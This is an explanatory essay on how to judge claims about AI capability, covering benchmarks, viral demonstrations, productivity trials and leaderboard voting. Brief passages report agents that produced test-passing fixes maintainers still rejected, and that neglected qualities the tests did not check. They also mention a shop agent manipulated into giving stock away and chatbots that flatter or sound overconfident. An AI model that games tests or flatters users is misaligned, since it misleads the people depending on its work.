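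METR saw Mythos 5 make poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to put first in an open-ended research task. METR (2026) judged its successor, Mythos 5.2, a "substantial step" above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. Anthropic had a chance to review and edit METR's summary of the Mythos 5.2 assessment before METR approved the final text.

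There are two plausible reasons why models do worse when people mark the work, and both may be true. The first is that companies can train models with automatic rewards for a correct proof or a working program, but have no such signal for a wise choice of research question. The second is that people are stricter judges than automatic tests. METR's maintainers rejected code that had already passed the automatic tests, so the drop in the models' scores came entirely from the change of judge. Comparing an automatic coding score with a human verdict on a research paper combines both effects, so it can't show how much of the difference is due to the models' lack of judgement.

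### Are benchmarks doomed?

Models master many new benchmarks within months, harder benchmarks can cost millions of dollars, and an employer still can't tell from a high score whether a model can do the job. A pessimist could use these points to argue against benchmarks. The host of Epoch AI's podcast put much of this argument to Burnham and Adamczewski, who gave rather different answers.

Burnham thinks this is close to "a golden age of benchmarking". More capable models give testers more to find out, so benchmarks may answer a smaller share of people's questions and still provide more information than before. He suggests judging their cost against the revenue of AI companies, which has grown too. Benchmark developers can release a few sample tasks early and move on if models solve them, which avoids spending months on a test that is out of date by the time it's released. He doesn't regard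 saturation as a failure, since it replaces a vague impression of progress with a definite result. He also suggests that if you spend half a day trying to get a system to do something you need, and it can't, you could turn that task into a benchmark.

Adamczewski agrees that benchmarks will survive because people want a quick way to compare new models, but he takes the gap between scores and real work more seriously. In 2020, he would have expected AI that could answer advanced science questions like GPQA's to affect the economy much more than models actually had by the time they got half of those questions right. He suspects that long, complicated work may be inherently hard to capture in a test.

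Burnham replies that people should read benchmarks more literally. A high score on GPQA means that a model can answer self-contained science questions at graduate level. It doesn't measure the ability to do scientific research. GDPval's tasks are also self-contained. If models master them, office workers may be able to delegate such tasks, much as programmers now delegate bug fixes, but their jobs involve much more than these tasks.

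Both men build benchmarks for a living, so they have a reason to defend them. Their answer on saturation is persuasive, since testers keep finding things that models can't do. It's also sound to read a score literally, as a measure of performance on that test alone, but this leaves out much of why people were interested in scores. Hardly anyone needs a model to sit a science exam. People hope the score carries over to other tasks, and as Adamczewski says, it's hard to know how similar those tasks have to be.

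Harder benchmarks can close some of the gap between scores and quality of work. The traditional recipe for a benchmark called for short, text-only tasks that are easy to mark and that experts do better than AI. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls this recipe obsolete and proposes dropping at least one of its requirements.

| Requirement to drop | What testers could use instead |
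|---|---|
| **Text only** | Photographs of furniture parts, which the model matches to steps in the manual. Top models got about 40% right in spring 2026 |
| **Short tasks** | A long series of card games, to see whether the model learns from experience, or a very large software project |
| **Easy marking** | Work that people already judge for one another, such as law review articles or entries in a short-story contest |
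| **Experts do better** | Unsolved mathematics problems whose solutions a computer can check, or programs that can always run faster |

The benchmarks in the third row come closest to testing whether a score reflects good work, because the people marking the work apply a standard they already use. This approach has worked at least once, at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the students' proofs. But mathematics has unusually clear standards, and METR's maintainers disagreed with past decisions on almost a third of the human fixes they saw. Benchmarks of this type will therefore need several judges for each piece of work, which makes them slower and more expensive.

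### What would settle the question

A decisive study would measure both benchmark scores and the quality of real work for the same models. Testers could give ten models with widely spaced scores the same hundred real jobs, chosen from fields that benchmarks cover poorly. The people who normally accept or reject such work would judge the results without knowing who or what had produced them. Before seeing any judgements, the testers would publish the acceptance rate they expected for each model based on its score.

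If the predictions were close to correct, employers could rely on leaderboards even for work that no benchmark covers. If scores rose from 60% to 90% while acceptance barely changed, the critics would be right, at least about those fields. METR's study of maintainers suggests a result between these two, in which models with higher scores tend to do better work but the scores don't show how much better.

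People often work alongside a model instead of handing it the whole job, so a full answer also needs a test of what they achieve with its help. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot for such a test. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave each of them eight working hours to speed up the same script for fine-tuning an AI model. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast.

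On this task, the newer model clearly helped people more. But a computer can time a script, so the pilot covers work where benchmarks were already most trustworthy. METR could repeat it with a task such as writing a market report, graded by an editor who doesn't know which model each writer used. If the higher-scoring model had a similar advantage there, it would be much harder to argue that scores matter only for work a computer can check.

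## What does one striking success or failure show?

METR's pilot compared people who had the same task and the same amount of time. Most news about AI includes no such comparison. Someone posts that an agent did something remarkable or botched something simple, and readers never see the attempts that nobody thought worth posting.

Suppose an AI system succeeds at some feat 1% of the time, and 300 people each try it once. The chance that all 300 fail is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so there is about a 95% chance that at least one person has a success to post. Even if every post is honest, readers will badly overestimate how often the system succeeds. This is a *selection effect*, a distortion that arises when the cases people see are not a random sample.

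The same arithmetic applies to viral failures. If a system succeeds 99% of the time and 300 people each try it once, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them has a failure to post. The table gives the chances of at least one success and at least one failure for systems of very different quality, with the same number of tries.

| True success rate | Chance that someone has a success to post | Chance that someone has a failure to post |
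|---|---|---|
| **0.1%** | 26% | Almost 100% |
| **1%** | 95% | Almost 100% |
| **50%** | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| **99%** | Almost 100% | 95% |
| **99.9%** | Almost 100% | 26% |

If a system has millions of users and succeeds anywhere from 1% to 99% of the time, people will almost certainly have both triumphs and blunders to post. A reader who sees one of each has learned very little about which row of the table the system belongs in. Even a system that succeeds 99.99% of the time will produce a steady stream of blunders with that many users.

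The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. They aren't if a model has a consistent blind spot, in which case anyone who asks the same question will get the same wrong answer. A failure that readers can reproduce is much better evidence than a screenshot.

Announcing an attempt beforehand removes most of the selection. If a team promises to try a feat once and report the result either way, a system with a 1% success rate will pass only one time in a hundred. A success would then be good evidence that the true rate is well above 1%.

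Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* shows how much the choice of case can matter. Two of the company's models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, designed proteins for 15 targets, and a design counted as a hit if it bound to its target. Both models had hit rates above 20% across the whole set, but the rates for individual targets ranged from zero to 90%. Someone who wrote about only one target could report that AI gets nine designs in ten right or that it can't design proteins at all, depending on which target they chose.

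### A shop that lost money, then made some

A viral failure shows that one version of a model, with one prompt and one set of tools, failed on one occasion. That version may be out of date by the time most readers hear the story, so it is useful to try the task again on a newer model. People rarely do this, but Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests agents, repeated a test in which a model ran a shop.

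In 2025 an agent nicknamed Claudius, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ran a small shop in Anthropic's office for several weeks. It managed the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers. The shop lost money through poor planning, excessive discounts and hallucination (stating invented things as fact), according to a survey of such projects by Kapoor and colleagues.

The partners then ran a second phase with newer models and more locations. This time Anthropic said that Claudius made a profit every week. But when the partners invited staff at The Wall Street Journal to try to break the system, the staff still persuaded Claudius to give everything away. In a third phase, Andon Labs gave another Claude-based agent a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and told it to make a profit. The agent's job included hiring human employees.

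Anyone who cited the first shop as proof that AI can't run a business was out of date within a year. The second phase wasn't a clean retest, though, because the business changed along with the model. Claudius got better at trading with ordinary customers but was still easy to manipulate. That may be the second phase's most informative result, because a weakness that persists after an upgrade deserves more attention than one seen only once.

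Some failures persist in newer models. In February 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, had Claude Code and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas attempt three tasks from his own job: rebuilding a web interface for an economic model with 40 parameters, writing an article in Epoch AI's style, and moving an article from Google Docs to two websites. Formatting problems and hallucinations repeatedly hindered the work. When Epoch AI tried six newer models on its own work in November, none met its standard for an employee. The tasks may have differed, but two poor results nine months apart are stronger evidence about AI's ability to do office work than either result alone.

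The length of a demonstration also matters. In February 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the video game Pokémon Red on a public livestream and was stuck in one part for nearly 80 hours. Most children can finish the whole game in about 25. The model made a great many attempts in that time, so viewers could be confident that it couldn't get past that point without help. They couldn't be confident that the next model, or the same model with better tools, would also get stuck.

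### Ten problems that already had solutions

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, many of them easy to state and very hard to solve. Another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, runs a website that lists them and marks each as open or solved. In October 2025, the mathematician Mark Sellke posted that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems "listed as open" and made significant partial progress on eleven others, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*.

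Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice-president for science, claimed that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". The Decoder reports that other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim, and that its wording made it sound as if GPT-5 had worked out the proofs itself. Bloom, who maintains the list of problems, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". He explained that listing a problem as open means he personally doesn't know of a paper that solves it. GPT-5 had found papers that he had missed. Weil deleted the post. Demis Hassabis, who runs the rival laboratory Google DeepMind, commented "this is embarrassing", according to Slashdot.

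The error came from a small change of wording, from "listed as open", which was true, to "previously unsolved", which was false. Bloom could have explained the difference in a short email, which is why it helps to ask specialists about earlier work before posting a claim.

Some critics then made the opposite mistake. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had scraped answers off the internet and "regurgitated them as its own". By Bloom's account, the model had found references, and people at OpenAI had presented them as new solutions. Finding ten papers that the keeper of the list had overlooked is a useful ability, though not the one Weil advertised.

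Real solutions soon followed. In January 2026 amateurs used GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a proof-writing system from the start-up Harmonic, to solve problem 728 on Bloom's list. The mathematician Terence Tao judged that the AI had solved it more or less on its own. This time people searched the literature and found similar results but none that matched.

Readers were right to dismiss Weil's post, but those who also concluded that language models could only look up existing mathematics were proved wrong within three months. A false report of success leaves the evidence roughly where it stood before, so it doesn't show that the feat is impossible.

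### Who found the enzyme system?

Bloom could settle the Erdős dispute in a few sentences because the older papers were public. A dispute over credit is much harder to settle when the earlier work is private.

On September 23, 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a finding from the company's new biology laboratory, made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), about 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching DNA data. They started from more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases (enzymes that copy RNA into DNA), chose 3,500 systems for a closer look, and ended with readable reports on 20 of them.

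Anthropic announced a system that it named ART. It occurs in viruses that infect bacteria and has three parts: a reverse transcriptase that biologists already knew, a partner gene beside it, and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats, each about 200 letters long. CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool, has a similar row, which stores the short sequences that determine where its enzyme cuts. In laboratory tests of ART, human scientists found that infection with a virus led to distinct short RNA copies of the repeats. The repeats therefore seem to do something, but nobody knows what, and nobody has shown that the system edits genes.

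Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objected. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), reprinted from The New York Times, reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched its work. Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* adds that the team had studied these enzymes for four years and regularly used Anthropic's models for the last three, but had not yet published. Mestre worried that the team's conversations with Claude might have helped train later versions.

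Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' input, and that its molecular biologists had no access to such records. Recul reports that Mestre told CNN in October that "it is essentially the same finding". He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and said he couldn't show that it had. He thought it more likely that existing knowledge and human direction had contributed far more than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies.

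Few people dispute that the agents flagged the pattern. Outsiders can't yet check whether the agents were first, because that requires comparing Mestre's drafts with the preprint that Anthropic's team posted on October 11. Whether the agents worked alone depends on what the scientists put in the prompt and did afterwards. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists. He thinks such systems do grunt work very well when experts direct them. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London gave the agents more credit, because they took a broad direction and then judged for themselves what mattered in the data.

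If Claude learned the pattern from Mestre's team, the demonstration is weak evidence that agents can find something new. But if it didn't, Mestre's claim makes the agents look more capable, because they would have independently picked out in 21 hours something that specialists had thought worth years of study. The specialists presumably did much more in those years than notice it. So unless the agents had help from his work, the dispute over priority matters much more to Mestre's career than to the question of what AI can do.

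Other biologists objected to the word "discovery". *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, describes a viral post arguing that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the discovery comes when somebody works out what the cluster does. The head of the drugmaker Eli Lilly later endorsed the post. Feng Zhang, one of the pioneers of CRISPR, still called the work "genuinely intriguing". The evidence supports the fairly modest claim that agents searched an enormous set of DNA data and picked out a pattern that leading biologists think is worth studying.

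### The same code, opposite verdicts

People can also agree on every fact about a demonstration and still disagree about what it means. This happened twice in early 2026, with a compiler and a browser.

A compiler translates code people write into instructions a processor can run. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes setting 16 Claude agents to write a C compiler from scratch. After nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000 in fees, they had 100,000 lines of code that could compile Linux 6.9, the core of an operating system, for three types of processor. Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026) reports that the work took two weeks.

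A few weeks earlier, Wilson Lin of Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had run hundreds of GPT-5.2 agents nonstop for a week. They produced a web browser with more than a million lines of code. It could display simple websites but was far from ready for the public.

Both projects drew admiration and ridicule. Users complained on the projects' pages that the browser's welcome page hung and that the compiler couldn't compile "hello world", the tiny program that beginners write first, without extra setup. A compiler could handle Linux but fail on "hello world" because Linux's core includes its own versions of nearly everything it needs, while "hello world" relies on standard files that the compiler has to find on the user's computer.

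Kapoor and colleagues think readers disagreed because neither project was clear about what it was measuring. The table shows how people with different questions interpret the same facts.

| Fact | Can agents work productively for days on a well-defined task? | Can agents make software that people can use? |
|---|---|---|
| **The compiler can build Linux** | Strong evidence that they can | Encouraging, but users have other programs too |
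| **It failed on "hello world" as supplied** | Almost irrelevant | A serious fault |
| **The browser has over a million lines** | They kept producing code for a week | A burden, because somebody has to maintain it |
| **It displays only simple sites** | Real progress on a very hard task | Nobody would switch to it |

Many complaints were about qualities that are hard to specify, such as reliability and ease of maintenance. An agent that has to pass many tests has little reason to work on anything they don't check, much like the agents whose fixes METR's maintainers rejected.

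Expert readers can judge some of those qualities by looking at the code. Willison (2026) links to a review of the compiler by Chris Lattner, who created some of the most widely used compiler software. Lattner was generally impressed. He also argued that design and long-term maintenance matter more as AI automates the writing of code, which is close to what the critics had said about usable software.

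Readers also had to work out how independent the agents had been. Carlini wrote that agent teams work "without active human intervention". InfoQ's headline, *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026), adds the qualification in its last word, which a skimming reader could easily miss.

Large numbers can make a demonstration look impressive even when it lacks a clear target. In February 2026 Derrick Choi of OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3 Codex had run for 25 hours and written 35,000 lines of code to build a design tool. According to Kapoor and colleagues, his post didn't seriously analyse what the finished tool could and couldn't do. The hours and lines of code aren't evidence of skill on their own, because a worse agent might need more of both.

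### A conversation that never took place

Unlike the compiler and the browser, the video Google used to introduce its Gemini model in December 2023 was not what it appeared to be. In the video, a person drew a duck, moved cups around and made hand gestures while a voice commented immediately, as if Gemini were watching and listening.

Google's staff had created the conversation in the video by giving Gemini still images from the footage with typed prompts, then adding the speech afterwards. In one scene the person silently made the gestures for rock, paper and scissors, and Gemini's voice named the game. Google's written account of the demonstration showed that the real prompt had contained all three gestures together, with a hint that they belonged to a game. In a note under the video, Google said it had reduced delays and shortened the answers, but it didn't mention the still images or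 the typing.

Gemini had produced the answers, so the video gave some evidence of how well it understood pictures. But people had been impressed by its apparent ability to converse live, and the video gave no evidence about that. If anything, viewers who knew about the staging had reason to doubt that ability, since a company that could film a live conversation would probably have done so.

By 2025 anyone with Google's Gemini app could talk to the model about whatever their phone's camera was pointing at. The scene staged in the video had become an ordinary feature in about a year and a half, but nobody could have predicted that timing from watching it.

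### Were the sceptics right?

The sceptics found real faults in all these demonstrations. Their opponents reply that the faults were a poor guide to what came next. In their experience, AI feats that are dismissed as rare, expensive or flawed tend to become routine soon afterwards.

The compiler supports this reply because Carlini had tried the task on a series of models. Anthropic's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026) says that earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 was the first to write one that passed large sets of tests, but it still couldn't handle large real projects. The compiler written by Opus 4.6 could build Linux. Someone who had seen only the Opus 4.5 version might reasonably have called it a toy, but that judgment would have been out of date within months.

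In early results from the MirrorCode benchmark, the best agents also rebuilt other programs, including one of about 16,000 lines, but not the largest ones. Every task came with documentation and a working copy of the program to check against, so these results are evidence about programs with an exact specification rather than software in general.

Another feat from February 2026 generalized much less well. An engineer at Cloudflare, an internet services company, used Claude to recreate Next.js, a popular toolkit for building websites, on top of a different set of tools called Vite. The announcement of the new version, vinext, advertised 94% coverage of Next.js for $1,100. Kapoor and colleagues report that later analyses found persistent security weaknesses and little reason to expect the same result on other kinds of software. Claude had relied heavily on tests and infrastructure that people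 had already built for Next.js and Vite.

C compilers and Next.js were unusually good candidates because both already had plenty of tests. Few companies have such thorough tests for their own software. A manager who read the announcement and expected to replace an old payroll system for $1,100 would probably be disappointed, because there may be no complete record of what the old system does. Before assuming that agents can repeat a feat on other jobs, it helps to list what the agent was given and ask how many of those jobs come with the same things.

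The claim that sceptics were "often" overtaken also has a selection problem. People retell stories of dismissed feats that became routine and forget the feats that led nowhere. Nobody has a complete list of both, so nobody knows what proportion became routine. Kapoor and colleagues plan to keep a running list of open-world evaluations, with the lessons and limits of each. That would be a start if someone also recorded what happened to each ability a year later.

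The two camps can both be right about the same demonstration, because "it worked once, with help, for $20,000" describes the present and "it will soon be cheap" is a forecast. The compiler, the Erdős problems and live conversation all suggest that the forecast is worth taking seriously, but Vinext suggests that people should make it separately for each kind of work.

### Questions to ask of a viral claim

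A few questions will catch most of the problems above. They apply to failures as well as successes.

- How many attempts were there? Count those by other people and on other tasks. If a post doesn't give a number, assume there were many. For a failure, ask how often the same system gets the task right.
- What did people do? Their help may include choosing a promising task, writing the tests, restarting the agent and throwing away bad drafts. The full prompt and the logs are the best evidence. For a failure, ask whether a competent user would have given the agent more information or better tools.
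- What did it cost? Include the failed runs and the hours people spent on preparation. A cost of $20,000 puts a feat out of reach for most individuals today, but not for a company or a government.
- Who checked the result, and against what standard? A proof checker or Apple's review team has less reason to be generous than the company that built the model. An expert who has no stake in the result is useful too, especially if the standard was public before the attempt.
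- Had anyone done it before? Search the literature and ask the people who would know. If a solution was already on the internet, ask whether the system could have found it there or in its training data.
- Have outsiders repeated it? They should use the same prompt and settings, then change some details of the task to see whether the result holds. For a failure, they should also try the current version of the model.

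Few posts answer all six questions, but a missing answer doesn't make a claim false. The number of attempts matters more when a post implies that AI now does a task regularly than when it says only that AI has done it once.

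## Can people tell how good a model is by using it?

People who test a model on their own work know how many times they tried, while readers of a viral post rarely know how many attempts it took. But testers usually try only a few tasks, so their estimate of the model's success rate is rough. If a model succeeds at seven tasks out of ten, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 89%, according to the Wilson interval, a standard 95% range for small samples.

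A model that fails 26% of the time still has a 5% chance of succeeding ten times in a row, so ten successes are less conclusive than they feel. A manager who lets a model write a weekly report after seeing ten good drafts could still get a bad one about once a month. To rule out a failure rate above 5% with 95% confidence, she would need to see 59 successes in a row.

Comparing two models is harder still. Suppose one succeeds 80% of the time and the other 60%, a difference most users would care about. If someone gives each model ten tasks, the worse one has about a 10% chance of completing more tasks and a 12% chance of a tie. Reliably distinguishing a model that succeeds 70% of the time from one that succeeds 80% of the time takes nearly 300 tasks for each. Small trials are much better at detecting large differences. If last year's model completed one task in ten and this year's completes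 nine, luck is very unlikely to explain the difference.

### Errors that more tries won't fix

A longer trial doesn't help someone testing the wrong system, such as the cheaper model behind a free app. Anyone who gave up on chatbots in 2025 is remembering models that developers have since replaced several times.

Poor prompting can also hide what a model can do. In Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, people did short tasks with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and more than 70% of their conversations consisted of one prompt and one answer. One prompt may be enough for a simple task, but people who approach harder work the same way don't find out what the model would do if they corrected it or gave it a document they had left out.

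Style can make a model seem better than it is. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) points to research suggesting that models sound too certain partly because developers train them on people's preferences, and people prefer answers that sound certain. Flattery can have a similar effect. An entrepreneur whose chatbot praises her business plan may well conclude that the chatbot has good judgement.

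People are least likely to notice that they have misjudged an answer when it is outside their own field. A programmer can run code to see whether it works, but a patient can't easily check an explanation of a scan. She can tell whether it is clear, polite and consistent with what she already believes, but a wrong explanation can have all of these qualities. This problem is common because people often ask for help when they don't know the answer.

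### The developers who thought they were faster

Even experts working in their own field can misjudge how much a model helps them. The best-known evidence is a controlled trial that METR ran in early 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

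The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had cut their time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

The evidence that they misjudged the effect is stronger than the evidence for the size of the slowdown. If the true slowdown were only 2%, at the bottom of the interval, their estimate would still have been off by 22 percentage points. The 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts whom the researchers asked for forecasts did no better. On average, both groups predicted that AI would cut the time by almost 40%.

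A developer does each task only once, either with AI or without it, so nobody sees how long the same task would have taken the other way. It is easy to notice a hundred lines of code appearing in seconds and overlook the time spent on prompts and corrections, which comes in small pieces. Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting, reviewing the model's output and doing nothing visible on the screen.

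People may also mistake easier work for faster work. In the GPT-4o experiment, AI lowered people's ratings of their effort by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale but made them no faster overall. Some of METR's developers also said working with AI took less effort, though the researchers couldn't tell whether this contributed to the slowdown.

The 19% figure comes from programmers who knew their projects extremely well and used early-2025 tools, so it isn't a reliable estimate of how AI affects programmers now. The misjudgement may last longer, because it depends on how people perceive their own work as well as on the tools.

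In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found a similar error among 2,691 people doing much simpler tasks, such as adding two numbers or naming an Olympic medallist. People expected AI to save 55.7 seconds per task on average, but it saved 7.5. On the easier tasks, it added 10 seconds, largely because writing a prompt took longer than answering the question. These results are weak evidence about tasks that take a day. Different people made the predictions and did the tasks, so some of the error might have disappeared with practice.

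A further experiment tested that possibility. The researchers randomly assigned people to do two tasks either with AI or alone, then let them choose whether to use AI for two more easy tasks. Those who had started with AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. A few minutes of using AI also made people more likely to overestimate the time it would save.

### Why METR couldn't repeat the trial

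METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It involved 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026), but warned that the data were unreliable. The table compares METR's new estimates with the original one. A minus sign means that tasks took less time with AI.

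| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Original 16, early 2025** | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| **10 of the original 16, from August 2025** | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| **47 new developers, from August 2025** | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates suggest that AI saved time, but both intervals include zero. The larger problem is that the trial probably missed the people and tasks that AI helped most. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

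Suppose AI halves the time for five of a developer's ten tasks and makes no difference to the others. If the developer leaves those five out of the trial, the results will show no effect from AI, however carefully the researchers run it.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. One developer didn't finish any of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

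METR thinks that the estimates probably understate the benefit, and that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before. That is plausible, but it relies partly on developers' own reports, which the original trial gave good reason to distrust. The refusals show that many developers would give up paid work rather than go without AI. They might do that because AI saves them hours, or because it spares them the most tedious part of the job.

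Developers may also be able to tell which tasks AI will help with. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of the new data, estimated a speed-up of 6% overall but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If that difference is real, developers had some idea of where AI was useful, even if they misjudged how useful it was.

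### Three times as fast at what?

When a trial is difficult to run, researchers can instead ask people how much AI helps them. METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, academics and company founders, between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. But when METR asked in three ways how much more *value* they produced with AI, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

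These answers can both be true. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of her data in an hour instead of three days. But without AI she would never have bothered to build it, and her project may be only slightly better for it. Epoch AI makes the same point about estimates of time saved in its own study of coding agents. Without AI, engineers would have built less or built something different, so the hours needed to reproduce everything they made overstate what they gained.

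METR also had reasons to doubt the more modest figures for value. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they were more realistic or because they were overcorrecting. Seven people reported at least a tenfold increase in two or more of their answers. METR could examine the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the increase. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the survey may have attracted those with the strongest opinions.

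The respondents' memories also fit poorly with the original trial. The median respondent recalled AI multiplying the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025. METR was measuring a slowdown at about that time, although with different people doing different work.

Changes in how much time people say AI saves them are a poor measure of changes in the models. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) describes a survey by the software company Atlassian, in which the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. Coding models improved a great deal over that year, so worse tools are unlikely to explain the drop. Developers may have started counting the time they spend correcting AI's work, or they may have got so used to AI that they no longer remember how long things took without it.

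### More code, fewer releases

Records of finished work avoid some of these problems because they don't rely on anyone's memory. In June 2025 a software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, a 2.09-fold increase.

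The researchers could link an increase of about 1.5 times to developers' own use of AI. The rest of the increase happened for everyone at about the same time in early 2026, and AI may or may not have caused it. The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

Much of the burden fell on code reviewers. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, and the share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68% as the company relied more on automatic reviewers. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is reassuring, but that measure misses many faults. A programmer there who felt much more productive at writing code would have been right, but might not have noticed the extra work for a colleague.

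Experiences also varied widely within the company. The heaviest users of AI produced about three times as many pull requests as before, while light users gained nothing. Productive people may use AI more, so this doesn't prove that heavier use would help everyone. The estimated gain was 44% in newer projects and 12% in older ones, which was too small to distinguish from chance. Two colleagues could therefore give opposite but accurate accounts of how much the same tools helped them.

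The gain shrinks further as code becomes finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They compared people who had started using AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

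| What the researchers counted | Amount compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| **Lines of code** | 17.3 times |
| **Commits (saved sets of changes)** | 2.8 times |
| **Pull requests** | 2.5 times |
| **Projects worked on** | 1.5 times |
| **Releases of finished software** | 1.3 times |

The commits row shows the 180% rise in coding activity that people often quote, and the last row shows a 30% rise in releases. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers didn't estimate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents can't release software directly, so the 30% comes from the earlier tools.

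Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to the steps that people still do. Suppose a job takes five hours of writing code and five hours of testing, review and decisions. If AI makes the writing three times as fast, the whole job takes 6.7 hours instead of 10, which is only 1.5 times as fast. Even if the writing took no time, the job would be only twice as fast. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a similar obstacle in data from 718 companies. After companies adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and more changes needed revision.

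Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose on most, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any. The extra apps may be poor, or good ones may need longer to attract users.

None of these three studies asked developers how productive they felt, so they don't measure misjudgement directly. But they do show why an honest user can be badly wrong about AI's impact, since the step people see most closely is the one that has sped up the most.

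### Asking everyone to vote

One way to deal with the limits of individual testing is to combine many people's judgements. The best-known attempt is the website Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor types a request, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Hiding the names keeps a model's reputation from influencing the vote, and the large number of votes greatly reduces the role of chance.

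Counting each model's wins would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents. The site therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that also works for chess and other games. Each AI model gets a rating. If A's rating is *d* points above B's, the probability that a voter prefers A, leaving ties aside, is

*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

With equal ratings, *P* is 50%. If A leads by 100 points, it should win 64% of the time, and if it leads by 400 points, it should win 91% of the time. The site chooses the ratings that make its recorded votes most likely.

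Like a capability index, the ratings can compare models that were never matched against each other. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, A is rated 200 points above C and should beat it 76% of the time. That inference can fail if voters like A's style but like C's even more. The method also assumes that the votes are a fair sample of each model's results.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena's rankings, which are based on users' votes, were not fair. They examined data covering about two million votes and found that some companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the site.

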